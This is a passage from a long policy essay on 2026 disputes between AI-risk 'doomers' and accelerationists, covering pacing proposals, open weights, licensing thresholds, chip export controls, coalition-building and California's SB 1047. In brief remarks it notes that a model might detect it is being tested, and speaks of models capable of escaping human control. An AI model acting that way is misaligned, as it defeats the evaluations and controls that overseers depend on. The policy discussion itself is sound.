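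His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, which some bank supervisors already get. Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, and governments would help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Democratic governments would then try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately.

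Amodei thought that slowing down had made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn little about alignment from the weak models of the time. He compared studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He believed that there was now plenty to study and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. In Nick Bostrom's model, too, there is a case for delay late in development. Someone who signed the 2023 letter could fairly answer that governments might have inspection tools by now if they had started building them then.

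### How people received it

Altman and Elon Musk quickly backed Amodei. Demis Hassabis was more cautious but also supportive. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) also lists Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, as a supporter. Altman wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness" (ABC News, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*, 2026). Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, disagreed.

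President Trump rejected the idea of a slowdown in AI within two days. *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he first told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins. He then called an AI takeover a hoax in a series of posts. ABC News reported that in the same series he described a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres that pleased only China, and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them.

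Marc Andreessen's theory is that bootleggers support regulation because they expect it to hurt their competitors more. This puts the accelerationists in an awkward position, because Trump, their most powerful ally, thinks regulation would ruin Anthropic and OpenAI, while Andreessen, their best-known writer, thinks it would protect them. The White House's actions were also milder than Trump's posts. By the end of the month, it had taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and had endorsed something like Amodei's evaluators in its accord with the companies.

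Ben Goertzel, a researcher who has worked on human-level AI for decades and wants it decentralised, objected on different grounds. In *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”*, Goertzel (2026) conceded that much of what the worried insiders said was reasonable, but thought their sincere worry was mixed with "crass self-interest" and a kind of elitism. He argued that people want to look after both themselves and their group, can't fully do both, and hide the conflict from themselves with flattering stories. Amodei may therefore be honest about his motives and still be wrong about them. Goertzel also argued that harm comes mostly from what competition does to people and institutions, and that looking for the right people to control AI is therefore a mistake.

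The psychology doesn't help much in judging the policy, because it applies to everybody, including Goertzel by his own account. The suspicion of self-interest is more specific, because if every company slows down equally, the one in front stays in front. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei wrote his essay. Karpf agreed with him about commercial pressure and concluded that the industry should not police itself. Goertzel's remark about the right hands also applies to the plan, which has democracies coordinate first and approach China later. According to Goertzel, Beijing denounced the essay as fearmongering and a "Cold War playbook" presented as safety.

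Team Human's public campaign, *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, is blunter and asks people to sign a statement demanding "a global slowdown through international agreements". Popular video makers, including Mark Rober and the science channel Kurzgesagt, lead the campaign and claim a combined total of more than 300 million subscribers. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, is to deliver the signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels. The campaign's site mentions extinction alongside scams, deepfakes and artists who have to compete with copies of themselves, so it may attract people who have never thought about superintelligence. The subscriber count doesn't show how many people will sign, and signing takes only a few seconds, so even a large number of signatures may not show strong support.

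### Is the option to slow down a compromise?

Preparing ways to slow AI development would barely delay it, and accelerationists have a reason to support this preparation. If a serious AI disaster happens and governments have no measured way to respond, they will use crude methods, such as ordering data centres to shut down. Governments could also use the same tools to see what China is training.

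Accelerationists can reply that a government can't slow AI permanently if it has no means of slowing it. They can also point to how fast the requests have grown. Amodei signed the July statement, which asked for tools, and by September he was asking for a slowdown. On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law with limits on AI that improves AI. According to Parekh, the law would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to help build the next one, and would block training or release when a model's abilities had outpaced its safeguards.

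Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". But Anthropic had already put off the first stage of training its next model from November to January at the earliest, and had halted the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. It also adopted a 14-day version of the waiting period, during which it may still use the new model for safety work. These are pauses in a loose sense, but they are short, and Amodei presented them as experiments.

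Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause if their models reached specified danger thresholds. Doomers can cite this as evidence that companies abandon voluntary limits when those limits start to matter. It is also evidence against the idea that every restriction on AI keeps getting tighter, although accelerationists mainly fear laws, which are harder to drop than company policies.

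The Institute for Progress has come closest to a bargain. It recommends that the United States use its talks with China to draft joint guidelines for rapid growth in AI capabilities and prepare ways to verify them. In the same recommendations, it asks Congress to make sure companies can build data centres in America. Accelerationists would get construction now, and doomers would get verification methods that might be ready when they are needed. Accelerationists could also ask for a trigger written in advance and an end date that only a new vote could extend.

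This could work as a compromise between people who disagree about how dangerous AI is, but it does little to settle disagreement about whether governments would ever give the power back. Guillaume Verdon would presumably refuse it on any terms. Many doomers would find it too slow, because a verification system that diplomats finish in 2029 is not much use if superintelligence could arrive in early 2028, as Nikola Jurkovic forecast.

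### Open weights

A company can't withdraw a model once it has released the weights, because anyone who downloaded them keeps them, whereas it can withdraw a model that runs only on its own computers within hours if something goes wrong. Users can also retrain a released model to remove its safeguards, usually for far less than the model cost to build. Doomers object to releasing weights because it is permanent, while many accelerationists favor it for that reason, since no government or company can later take the model away.

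The French developer Mistral made the accelerationist argument after the Future of Life Institute gave it a failing grade for safety. Mistral told Axios that the institute's approach penalises open models, whose users can build in whatever controls they need. It also warned about "a handful of companies deciding, behind closed doors, what's safe for everyone else". The second point is good, and the companies' retreat from their pledges supports it. The first is weaker, because users who can add controls can also remove them. Independent scrutiny helps researchers find flaws in an open model, but the developer cannot repair copies that other people already have.

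Open weights also make a pause harder to enforce, because inspectors can watch a few dozen large data centres but not everyone who is trying to improve a copy of a capable model. This matters more the closer the best open models are to the frontier.

In the United States, the argument over open models now also involves China. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the company relied heavily on Qwen, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, because it was good, fast and cheap. That year, a bipartisan group in Congress proposed a bill to keep Chinese AI out of federal agencies, and the White House's AI Action Plan encouraged American developers to release open models.

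China hawks fall somewhere between the other groups. They would restrict the use of Chinese open models, a policy that supporters of open weights dislike, but they would also encourage more open releases in America, which doomers dislike. Any purely American limit on open weights would also be weaker because businesses could still download Chinese models.

A delay is the most promising compromise. Developers would have to wait to release a model's weights until closed models of similar ability had been in use for some time. Defenders could then use the stronger closed models to repair software before attackers could get the weaker open ones for free. Parekh reports Amodei's view that American laboratories are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China. If that is right, an American rule requiring an 18-month delay would give Chinese developers the market for open models, but a delay of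 about six months might not. Six months is plausibly enough time to fix a lot of software, but far too little to put air filters in every building. A delay would also only postpone the day when anyone could download a model capable of escaping human control.

### Licences and thresholds

Under a licensing system, a developer needs permission before it trains or releases certain models, so the law has to say which ones. The simplest test counts the arithmetic in a training run. By a common rule of thumb,

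operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where parameters are the model's adjustable numbers and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. A model with 500 billion parameters that trains on 30 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10^25 operations. That falls just short of 10^26, the line that California's SB 53 uses for its disclosure rules.

A developer can calculate a model's training compute before training starts, and an inspector can roughly check the figure against the chips and electricity used. But training compute is a poor measure of danger. A licence requirement for models trained with more than 10^26 operations would have missed most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. Lowering the threshold would cover those models but also many smaller companies, and legislators would have to keep lowering it as training methods improved.

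The alternative is a capability threshold, based on tests of what a model can do, such as whether it can break into real computer systems or carry out AI research unaided. This would catch a dangerous model even if it was cheap to build. But the developer can't be sure it needs a licence until it has paid to build the model, the model might detect that it is being tested, and the company could already be using it internally by the time the results arrive.

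Amodei has become the main advocate of a government veto. In June he proposed letting the government block the deployment of unsafe models, and warned that even more aggressive regulation might be needed later (Axios, 2026, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*). He stressed to ABC News that the government would use the power "in a narrow way" (Leath, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei calls for stronger regulation of AI*). By November he wanted government testers, or licensed private ones, to be able to block training inside a company too. An accelerationist who expects narrow powers to grow would say that the proposed power had already expanded before Congress passed it.

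Licensing can favour large companies even if nobody intends it to. Paperwork and testing cost about the same whatever the size of the applicant. A three-month review is a nuisance to a company with tens of billions of dollars in revenue, but it uses up a quarter of the money of a startup with a year's cash. Regulators will also tend to design their tests around the companies they already know.

A licensing rule would reach a challenger just as it was catching up with the leading companies, which is when competition does the most good. Supporters usually reply that licences would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, as in Amodei's outline, and that such companies can afford lawyers. This is true of the companies already there but may not be true of a challenger. A capability threshold could be worse for challengers than one based on computing power, because an unusually efficient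 newcomer would need the same approval as Google with a tiny fraction of its budget.

Some of this is fixable. Public money could pay for a newcomer's tests, and the law could let a release go ahead unless the regulator objected within, say, 30 days and gave reasons that a court could review. But somebody has to bear the burden of proof, and who bears it matters most when the evidence is unclear. METR found that much of the evidence it saw at Anthropic had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and the company's were quite uncertain how to combine it. Regulators who had to prove danger from evidence like that would rarely block a release, but requiring developers to prove safety might prevent most releases.

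The question could soon matter because Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress in January 2027. In *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, Stanton (2026) expects they could pass an AI bill, though the White House might not welcome it.

### Chip export controls

The United States restricts sales of its best AI chips to China. Accelerationists who care most about beating China have reason to support the restrictions. Those who dislike government control of trade oppose them, as does Nvidia, which makes the chips. Opponents also argue that the restrictions push Chinese companies to learn to do without American hardware. The Trump administration has constantly warned about China but has also partly lifted the restrictions.

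Doomers disagree just as much. Anthropic argues that Chinese laboratories have excellent researchers but are held back by a shortage of computing power, although loopholes in the controls have helped them stay close. A doomer can accept this and add that an American lead gives the United States time to slow down. *America First*, a 2026 Substack essay, goes further and asks whether the United States could set the pace of AI development on its own, given that no other country can produce a frontier model. If Amodei's estimate of the lead is right, it could do so for perhaps 6 to 12 months. That period might be longer if Chinese developers make much of their progress by copying American models, and it would be shorter if China could buy chips freely.

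Other people who worry about AI think the controls do harm. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces them partly to "compute governance", or governing AI through chips, and criticises the belief that whoever reaches human-level AI first wins everything. On the Effective Altruism Forum, the user alesziegler wrote that many respected people had condemned the easing of controls with arguments that made no sense, but had little confidence in this judgement. If stopping a race requires a treaty with China, restricting its access to chips may be a poor first step.

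Amodei wants to cooperate with China on safety without loosening the restrictions on chips. The United States did something similar during the Cold War, when it negotiated arms treaties with the Soviet Union while keeping advanced technology from it. But combining the two gives Beijing an easy reason to treat American talk of safety as a cover for staying ahead.

The United States might gain more from its export controls by offering to relax them in a trade. It could sell China better chips on condition that the chips report their location, or that inspectors may visit the data centres that use them. Nvidia would gain customers, hawks would learn where the chips were, and doomers would have the beginnings of a verification system. In return, hawks would have to accept a stronger Chinese industry, and some doomers would object to adding any computing power to the race. China might also refuse.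 In 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain suspected tracking and remote shutdown features in chips sold there. Nvidia denied that the chips had such features.

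## Should the two sides form a coalition?

Doomers and accelerationists could cooperate on a single bill or form a standing alliance that shares money and candidates. The idea has many supporters at The Curve, a yearly conference in Berkeley for people from every part of the AI debate. After the 2025 meeting, Anton Leicht, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, reported in *A Coalition For The Future* that few people there would have turned down a "grand bargain" giving doomers federal safety rules and accelerationists preemption. But he also heard people on each side ask whether the other would keep its word, and whether their own side might do better by tricking it.

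### Would early caution protect speed?

A half-joking post, *PauseAI and E/Acc Should Switch Sides*, argues that accelerationists should support safety measures now because one disaster could set AI back by decades. Anthropic made much the same argument for transparency. The post blames the long stagnation of nuclear power on Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima rather than on environmental activists.

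The other half of the joke is that PauseAI should want to go faster, because work on present-day harms might prevent the small disasters that would alarm people while doing nothing about superintelligence. The post compares this to improving a car's handling on rough ground so that it drives more smoothly off a cliff. It ends by telling readers to note the date it was posted, and warns that clever schemes in complex systems can have irreversible results. One commenter rejected the advice to doomers but thought the advice to accelerationists was right.

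A small sum shows how much caution the argument can support. For someone who cares only about speed, early rules are worth having when

d × h × D > c

- d is how much the rules reduce the chance of a serious accident.
- h is the chance that such an accident would bring harsh rules.
- D is the number of years of progress those harsh rules would cost.
- c is the number of years the early rules cost.

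Suppose early rules reduce the chance of an accident by five percentage points, half of such accidents lead to harsh rules, and harsh rules delay AI progress by 20 years. Early rules would then prevent an expected six months of delay. That would justify a disclosure law that delays progress by a few days, but not a one-year pause. The argument therefore supports roughly the measures that many accelerationists would already tolerate, and very little of what PauseAI wants.

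The value of h is hard to guess. Utilities were cancelling reactors before Three Mile Island, so the nuclear accidents probably get too much of the blame for nuclear power's decline. A commenter on the post also pointed out that all three accidents happened in civilian plants, so their effect on the nuclear arms race is unclear. If AI followed that pattern, governments might restrict commercial products after a disaster but continue developing military systems. That would deny accelerationists much of what they want without removing the danger that worries doomers.

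The Hugging Face hack is the nearest thing so far to a test of whether an AI accident would lead to harsh laws. It led to voluntary commitments instead, but nobody died, and a deadly accident might have a very different effect. Even if h is only 10%, the left side is about five weeks, which is longer than most disclosure laws would delay development. This is one of the better arguments for cooperation, because an accelerationist can accept it even if they think the idea of AI causing extinction is absurd.

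If doomers expect a disaster to bring the laws they want, they have an awkward incentive not to help prevent one. Most would presumably answer that a disaster would hurt people, and that frightened politicians are unlikely to write good laws.

### Asking without starting a fight

Robin Hanson advises avoiding the questions that people already fight over. *Policy Tug-O-War* (2007) describes policy as a space with thousands of dimensions, in which politicians and pundits pull on just a few ropes, such as higher or lower taxes. Political scientists have found that a single dimension explains 85% of the variation in votes in Congress. One more person on a rope barely moves it, and has little reason to be confident about which way it should go. Hanson would rather pull the rope sideways, which few people will resist because few have thought about that direction. For example, someone could leave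 the overall tax rate alone and change what the government taxes.

The main dispute in AI policy is over whether AI development should go faster or slower. Germ-killing lamps, secure software, the choice of which agency tests models, and most d/acc proposals are largely separate from that dispute.

Hanson admits that sideways proposals attract less support and attention. He adds in *To Oppose Polarization, Tug Sideways* (2019) that loyalists will suspect people who make such proposals of secretly helping the enemy. He recommends having no known position on the main question. For example, someone who wants a larger navy and a smaller army is easier to believe if they have never said how big the military budget should be.

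Most well-known doomers can't meet that condition because they became known for their position on the main question. When Daniel Kokotajlo asks for disclosure, an accelerationist can look up what else he wants. Dean Ball was a better messenger for the same proposal, and someone with no record on AI might be better still.

Richard Ngo (2024), who worked at OpenAI at the time, thinks safety advocates also provoke resistance by gaining power. In *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*, he calls their community "structurally power-seeking", meaning that its members tend to do things that greatly increase its power, whatever their motives. They raise a lot of money, seek influence in governments and companies, prefer to hire people who share their worries, and want to keep some research and model weights private. Outsiders can't see motives, so they look at who is gaining power and push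 back. Ngo counts the accelerationist movement around open-source AI as part of that backlash.

Ngo recommends informing the public, building safeguards against concentrated power, and caring more about whether officials are competent than about whether they already fear AI. Ngo also warns that people who believe it is their job to "ensure" a good outcome will want to control anyone who might spoil the plan.

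If this is right, a coalition with libertarian accelerationists could help doomers, because partners who dislike centralized power would be a check on them. A coalition with only the biggest AI companies would hurt them, because it would look a lot like the cartel Andreessen describes. It was odd for Ngo to warn others about seeking power while he was at OpenAI. He concedes that AI companies seek it too, but thinks the public already allows for that.

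A later reviewer gave Ngo's post a score of zero. The reviewer accepted its factual claims but thought polarisation was coming anyway. Americans have sorted so thoroughly into two political camps that any prominent issue tends to become partisan, and the reviewer thinks only something like proportional voting would change that. If the reviewer is right, the attention doomers need to pass laws would also make those laws partisan.

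Events in 2026 mostly support the reviewer. Coxon's thread reached a very large audience, and within days the president attacked the idea of a slowdown. Ngo's advice still seems useful on smaller questions, such as whether a bill aimed at the largest laboratories also needs to cover open weights.

### Can accelerationists keep stalling?

Fifteen months into Trump's second term, Leicht argued in *Failing the Future* that accelerationists were slowly losing. Despite a friendly president and Congress, they had not secured a moratorium on state AI laws, though there was no substantive regulation either. Their super PAC, Leading the Future, hoped to copy Fairshake, a cryptocurrency group that had frightened Congress by spending heavily against a few candidates. It attacked Alex Bores, the New York legislator behind a moderate AI safety law, but the attacks brought him publicity and donations.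 Leicht accepted that Bores might still lose. But a campaign meant to scare politicians needs obvious victories, and people were arguing about whether this one was working.

Leicht thinks stalling hurts accelerationists because people who deny the need for a law can't help write it. He also expects careless companies to cause incidents that turn voters against the whole industry. Widely available models trail the frontier by about nine months, so he thinks harmful misuse before the next presidential election is quite plausible. Populists on the left and right would then attack AI in the 2028 primaries, and moderates who like technology would have no record to defend.

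He wants accelerationists to use the period after the 2026 midterms to pass a bill that those moderates can campaign on. He expects it to include at least help for workers and some outside oversight of AI companies. He would also shift campaign money from attacks to supporting moderates. He warns doomers not to celebrate if the accelerationists collapse, because politicians in a hurry would probably improvise or borrow from the radicals.

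This argument is strong for an investor who expects to be in business in 2035, but weaker for someone who expects superintelligence by early 2028 and might only need to stall for another year or so. The bill also poses a problem, because to protect a moderate it has to look like real regulation of the industry, which accelerationists fear will grow. Leicht concedes that Leading the Future's committed funders won't go along with any of this and hopes that other donors will.

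The Democrats' victory in the midterms makes his point about borrowed time seem more plausible. Accelerationists could have offered a compromise from a position of strength in the spring, but from January they will need Democratic votes to pass anything.

### What doomers got from working with builders

Doomers have worked closely with AI companies before. Landau-Taylor (2025), in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, argues that this cooperation, and the publicity around it, produced the race they now want to stop:

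- **DeepMind:** Peter Thiel, the first investor, was a donor to the institute that became MIRI, and met DeepMind's founder at one of its events. Jaan Tallinn, another major donor to the movement, also invested early.
- **OpenAI:** Its founders drew on Yudkowsky's arguments and on a conference held by the Future of Life Institute. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, a large funder of effective altruist work, directed $30 million to OpenAI, and its leader Holden Karnofsky got a board seat in return.
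- **Anthropic:** Its founders left OpenAI citing concerns about alignment. They soon received $500 million from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose chief executive was one of effective altruism's biggest donors.

The movement also supplied AI laboratories with staff. From 2015 to 2022, its leaders invited the laboratories to speak and recruit at effective altruism conferences. Landau-Taylor says that in 2013 he asked two prominent rationalists whether their warnings might inspire people to build AI faster, and that both thought it entirely plausible.

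The history is fairly damning. Doomers probably made the AI race start sooner, though perhaps not by much. Researchers at Google invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and somebody would have been tempted to scale it up as chips got cheaper.

The terms of the cooperation also matter. Doomers gave money, talent and prestige at the start, and mostly got goodwill and a little influence in return. Helen Toner later took over Karnofsky's seat on OpenAI's board, and when she and three other directors fired Altman, he was back within a week. This is stronger evidence against alliances without enforceable terms than against alliances in general.

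Landau-Taylor expects the same mistake with governments. He thinks that if doomers persuade the US government that AI is all-important, the government will develop AI for the military, probably with the same researchers. Officials do now treat AI as a contest with China, but accelerationists have made that argument much more loudly than doomers have, so it seems unfair to put most of the blame on doomers.

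An ally whose income depends on building AI also has a lasting incentive to abandon the coalition. Mikhail Samin, a critic of Anthropic, accuses the company of lobbying against mandatory safety plans and mostly failing to support SB 1047, while attracting worried researchers by talking about alignment. Anthropic has since asked for a government veto over dangerous models, so the accusation fits its earlier behaviour better than its recent proposals.

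Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, thinks people are too cynical about AI companies' warnings. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics. Over half of the respondents put the chance that AI causes extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment at 10% or more. He adds that company heads were giving the same warnings before they had companies.

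This is good evidence that the warnings are sincere, but sincere people can still fool themselves, as Goertzel argued about Amodei. Vitalik Buterin's *Galaxy brain resistance* (2025) gives the example of people who argue that full automation will come eventually, so everyone should speed it up. A company could likewise justify almost any speed by arguing that it has to stay ahead for humanity's sake.

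### The dispute over "Against SURA"

In early November 2026, Alexander's *Against SURA* started a long public argument among doomers about whether to keep working with the more careful companies. SURA stands for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", Alexander's name for the position. According to the definition quoted in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026), its supporters want safety-minded companies to stop building frontier AI even if their rivals continue, worried employees to quit, and worried countries to restrict AI on their own.

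Alexander separates Plan A, which aims for a global pause, from Plan C, which covers what to do without one. In Plan C, careful companies build up a lead, pause among themselves when AI is about to become really dangerous, and use the lead to make one system safe. They release it just before the others catch up. Alexander prefers Plan A but thinks it will probably fail. If every worried researcher has quit by then, the people leading AI development will be those who never worried about the danger.

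Mowshowitz thinks this is Alexander's strongest point. But he doubts that ordinary resignations and calls to stop hurt Plan C much, and thinks they may even help it.

*Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) defends a milder form of unilateral pause, in which a company halts its capability research on its own terms, moves those staff to alignment and products, and resumes if no other company follows. Irving also questions whether a promise to pause if others pause is easier to get than a pause. To keep that promise, a company would eventually have to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals, which companies tend not to do. If so, the conditional promise that Stop the AI Race asks for is a bigger demand than it seems.

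Alexander also got support from outside the doomer camp. In *Three Points About AI Safety*, Decker (2026) sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within three years, and argues that companies need a lead and some market power to afford safety measures. Mechanize, an AI company, sponsored the post, though Decker says his views are independent. A doomer and a sceptic can therefore agree, but in this case on letting the leading companies keep going.

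Buterin objected to Plan C on 28 November. He thinks AI intellectuals in the San Francisco Bay Area have moved from "large-coalition" to "small-coalition" thinking. Roughly, small-coalition thinkers trust one group to win power and use it well, while large-coalition thinkers look for rules that would make the world better if everybody followed them.

Buterin holds Alexander to an idea that Alexander popularized in the 2010s, that honest argument is an "asymmetric weapon" because it works better for people who are right, whereas violence and rhetoric work equally well for anyone. A head start in AI also works equally well for anyone. Buterin also suspects that both sides have a good case in many conflicts, in which case a merciless side may destroy something valuable.

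EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) summarises Buterin's practical worry that if several laboratories adopt Plan C, each will see the others' speed as a danger and they will end up racing one another. The pressure to stay ahead would encourage them to keep secrets and trust fewer people. Besides d/acc, Buterin suggests splitting a model's weights between countries so that no organisation has the whole set.

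By this standard, a pact between doomers and the most careful companies would be a small coalition, even though it included both sides. It would leave out supporters of open weights, most other countries and nearly all of the public. A large coalition would include more of these groups, but it takes years to assemble, and Plan C is meant for a situation in which there isn't that much time.

Alexander replied that he favours bargains that benefit everyone, starting with a pause agreed by governments. In the passage quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), he objects only to asking the better side to surrender when bargaining fails. He thinks war is evil, for example, but wouldn't ask good people to desert the Ukrainian army. Pace thinks a better comparison is a militia that plans to overthrow the Mexican government before the drug cartels can, and promises to restore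 democracy afterwards. A government that had just stopped the cartels would be unlikely to reward the militia.

Which analogy fits depends largely on how much safer the careful company is. Here are some made-up numbers:

- A global pause has a 10% chance of happening, and humanity survives 90% of the time if it does.
- Without a pause, a careful company and a careless one are equally likely to win the race.
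- Resignations cut the careful company's chance of winning from 50% to 40%.

| Chance of survival if the careful company wins | Chance of survival if the careless company wins | Resignations are worth it if they raise the chance of a pause by more than |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0 points |
| 60% | 40% | about 4 points |
| 80% | 20% | about 12 points |

Pace's militia belongs in the top row and Alexander's Ukraine towards the bottom. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) expects Anthropic to end up with less than a month's lead to use for alignment. If that is right, the careful company would have little time to be careful, and the top rows look more realistic. But CA23 also grants that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices, a benefit of staying in the race that the table leaves out.

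### Weak measures and a blurred message

A doomer can also object that the measures both camps accept don't slow recursive self-improvement. A joint disclosure law might even do harm if companies could cite it as proof that somebody was dealing with the danger. Landau-Taylor reports that some doomers already complain of "safetywashing", in which safety benchmarks make today's methods look good enough.

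Accelerationists expect a weak law to lead to stronger ones, while some doomers expect it to satisfy everybody and end the discussion. California offers a little evidence for the first view, since SB 53 was milder than SB 1047 and people kept asking for stronger rules after it passed. That should reassure doomers, but it also gives accelerationists a reason to be careful about what they agree to.

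Compromise could still muddle what doomers tell the public. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks her colleagues worry far too much about over-regulation, because too little regulation would be so much worse. She thinks a halt is unlikely to last extremely long, and compares worrying about that to being on fire and refusing water for fear of never getting warm again. She also doesn't see the public as an uncontrollable force that is dangerous to rouse. If Grace is right, doomers should ask voters to help stop dangerous AI, and carefully balanced joint statements would get in the way.

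wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, is much less sure that AI development would restart. On this account, the recent speed of progress comes from investment, and investment depends on momentum. Markets scare easily, so a pause would probably cause an AI winter, with only the slow improvement of chips to push things forward. This is a dispute about q, the chance that a restriction becomes permanent. wolajacy makes a good case that restarting could take years. The case for "never" is weaker, because chips would keep improving and people would remember what AI had been able to do.

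A movement's message can blur when other people adopt its name. Landau-Taylor recounts that doomers called their cause "AI safety" until people with smaller worries, such as chatbots' political bias, adopted the phrase. They switched to "AI alignment", and the same thing happened. Yudkowsky then tried "AI notkilleveryoneism", which nobody could repurpose, but hardly anyone wanted to use it.

The usual answer is a division of labour, in which MIRI can keep demanding a ban while other groups bargain. Mowshowitz argues that the world as a whole should prepare for both plans even if no single group does. That seems right, and a loud demand for a ban may make the bargainers look moderate. But this division also makes it harder to persuade accelerationists to accept a deal, because they will want to know what they gain if half of the movement keeps attacking them.

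### Better partners elsewhere?

Accelerationists have money and access to the White House, but doomers might do better with partners who can bring in voters. Hollywood unions want to protect their members from generative AI. Some churches worry about its effect on children and families, and populists in both parties dislike the companies that make it.

Doomers, unions and parents want different laws. A contract that keeps screenwriters employed could satisfy a union, and age checks on chatbots could satisfy many parents, without affecting any AI training runs. In 2025, Leicht worried that campaigns about children would exploit grief to pass laws that solved nothing. Doomers could help these partners pass a law that doesn't address superintelligence.

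Accelerationists can turn to national security officials, who can offer contracts and a patriotic reason to build quickly. But these officials also like secrecy, export controls and a say in who uses the technology, which would hurt both chip companies and supporters of open weights. A libertarian accelerationist might get more freedom from a deal with Kokotajlo than from one with the Pentagon.

Leicht hopes both camps will resist these attractions, since they both believe AI will transform the world and most politicians don't. He asks each camp not to make beating the other a goal in itself. But the shared belief is a fairly weak bond, because it also raises the stakes of their disagreements.

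The other partners may still give doomers leverage, though. Accelerationists have little reason to bargain with doomers who have no other potential allies, but doomers start to look reasonable if the alternative is a populist majority that wants to block data centres. Doomers would have to stay on good terms with the populists without fully joining them, which is hard to do while reassuring accelerationists.

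### What would make a coalition last?

Each camp needs to hear the case from its own people. In the Benton Institute's *Breaking Up the Echo*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls such people "surprising validators". Most of us dismiss information that contradicts our convictions, but we may reconsider if it comes from someone we identify with. Glaeser and Sunstein argue in *Why Does Balanced News Produce Unbalanced Views?* that this dismissal can be rational. People who already agree with a message take it as confirmation, and people who disagree conclude that it is false, or perhaps that the other side is desperate.

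An accelerationist's view of a safety bill can depend heavily on who endorses it, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose an accelerationist thinks a bill has a 10% chance of being harmless. If doomers would endorse 95% of harmless bills and 90% of harmful ones, their endorsement raises that estimate only to 10.5%. If a fellow accelerationist would endorse 60% of harmless bills and 5% of harmful ones, that person's endorsement raises it from 10% to 57%.

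Ball and Buterin have both played this role, but it is hard to sustain because a validator who agrees with the other side too often stops being surprising. A new job can also make a validator's agreement less surprising. Ball signed the July statement on pacing as an OpenAI employee, so an accelerationist who suspects big AI companies of wanting a cartel would probably give that signature less weight than Ball's 2024 proposal.

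Reducing hostility might help too. Gamba (2025) asked 203 people to argue either their own side of an issue or the opposite side, in a debate or in writing, while their peers judged the results. Arguing the opposite side reduced both animosity and ideological polarisation, though the effects differed between debating and writing. The exercise is called an Ideological Turing Test, and Mowshowitz used the same name for his summary of Alexander's claims. *How to reduce partisan animosity* (Grossmann, 2023), a discussion with the sociologist Robb Willer, covers a larger project in which researchers tested 25 short interventions on Republicans and Democrats. Many reduced animosity, and the effects lasted.

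Keskinturk, in *Experiments Can't Reduce Partisan Animosity*, doubts that such results mean much. A single session may only bring certain thoughts to mind for a while, without changing long-standing attitudes. The experiments also tested ordinary people who had little to gain or lose, whereas lobbyists and investors can like each other and still want opposite laws. Friendlier relations probably help people find a deal, as they did for Ball and Kokotajlo, but are unlikely to make them keep it when that means giving up something they want.

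A coalition can last only if each side expects to lose more by cheating than it gains. In a standard model of repeated bargaining, suppose each side gains 3 points a year while both keep the deal. A side that cheats gains 5 points that year, but only 1 point a year afterward because the other side stops cooperating. Keeping the deal is worthwhile only if there is at least a 50% chance each year that the deal will still matter the next year.

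Short forecasts are a serious problem for a coalition, because someone who expects superintelligence in early 2028, as Jurkovic does, may care little about a bad reputation in 2029. A deal is therefore fragile if doomers give up something today in exchange for safety rules that companies will accept later. They would be in a similar position to OpenAI's donors, who gave their money first. A deal has a better chance if both halves take effect on the same day, outsiders can check compliance, and each side's concession ends automatically if the other breaks its promise.

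## Have they been able to bargain over American law?

Accelerationists and doomers have had to deal with each other over American law since 2024 because legislators kept writing AI bills. California and New York passed laws that doomers wanted and most accelerationists could tolerate. In Washington, people from both camps have spent more than a year discussing a trade in which Congress would set a federal safety standard and preempt state AI laws, but Congress had not passed it by early December 2026.

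### SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and the political arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored it. In its final form, the bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to:

- write a safety plan before training and follow it
- keep the ability to shut down every copy of the model under their control
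- hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass deaths or a cyberattack on infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage
- hire an outside auditor every year from 2026
- report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours.

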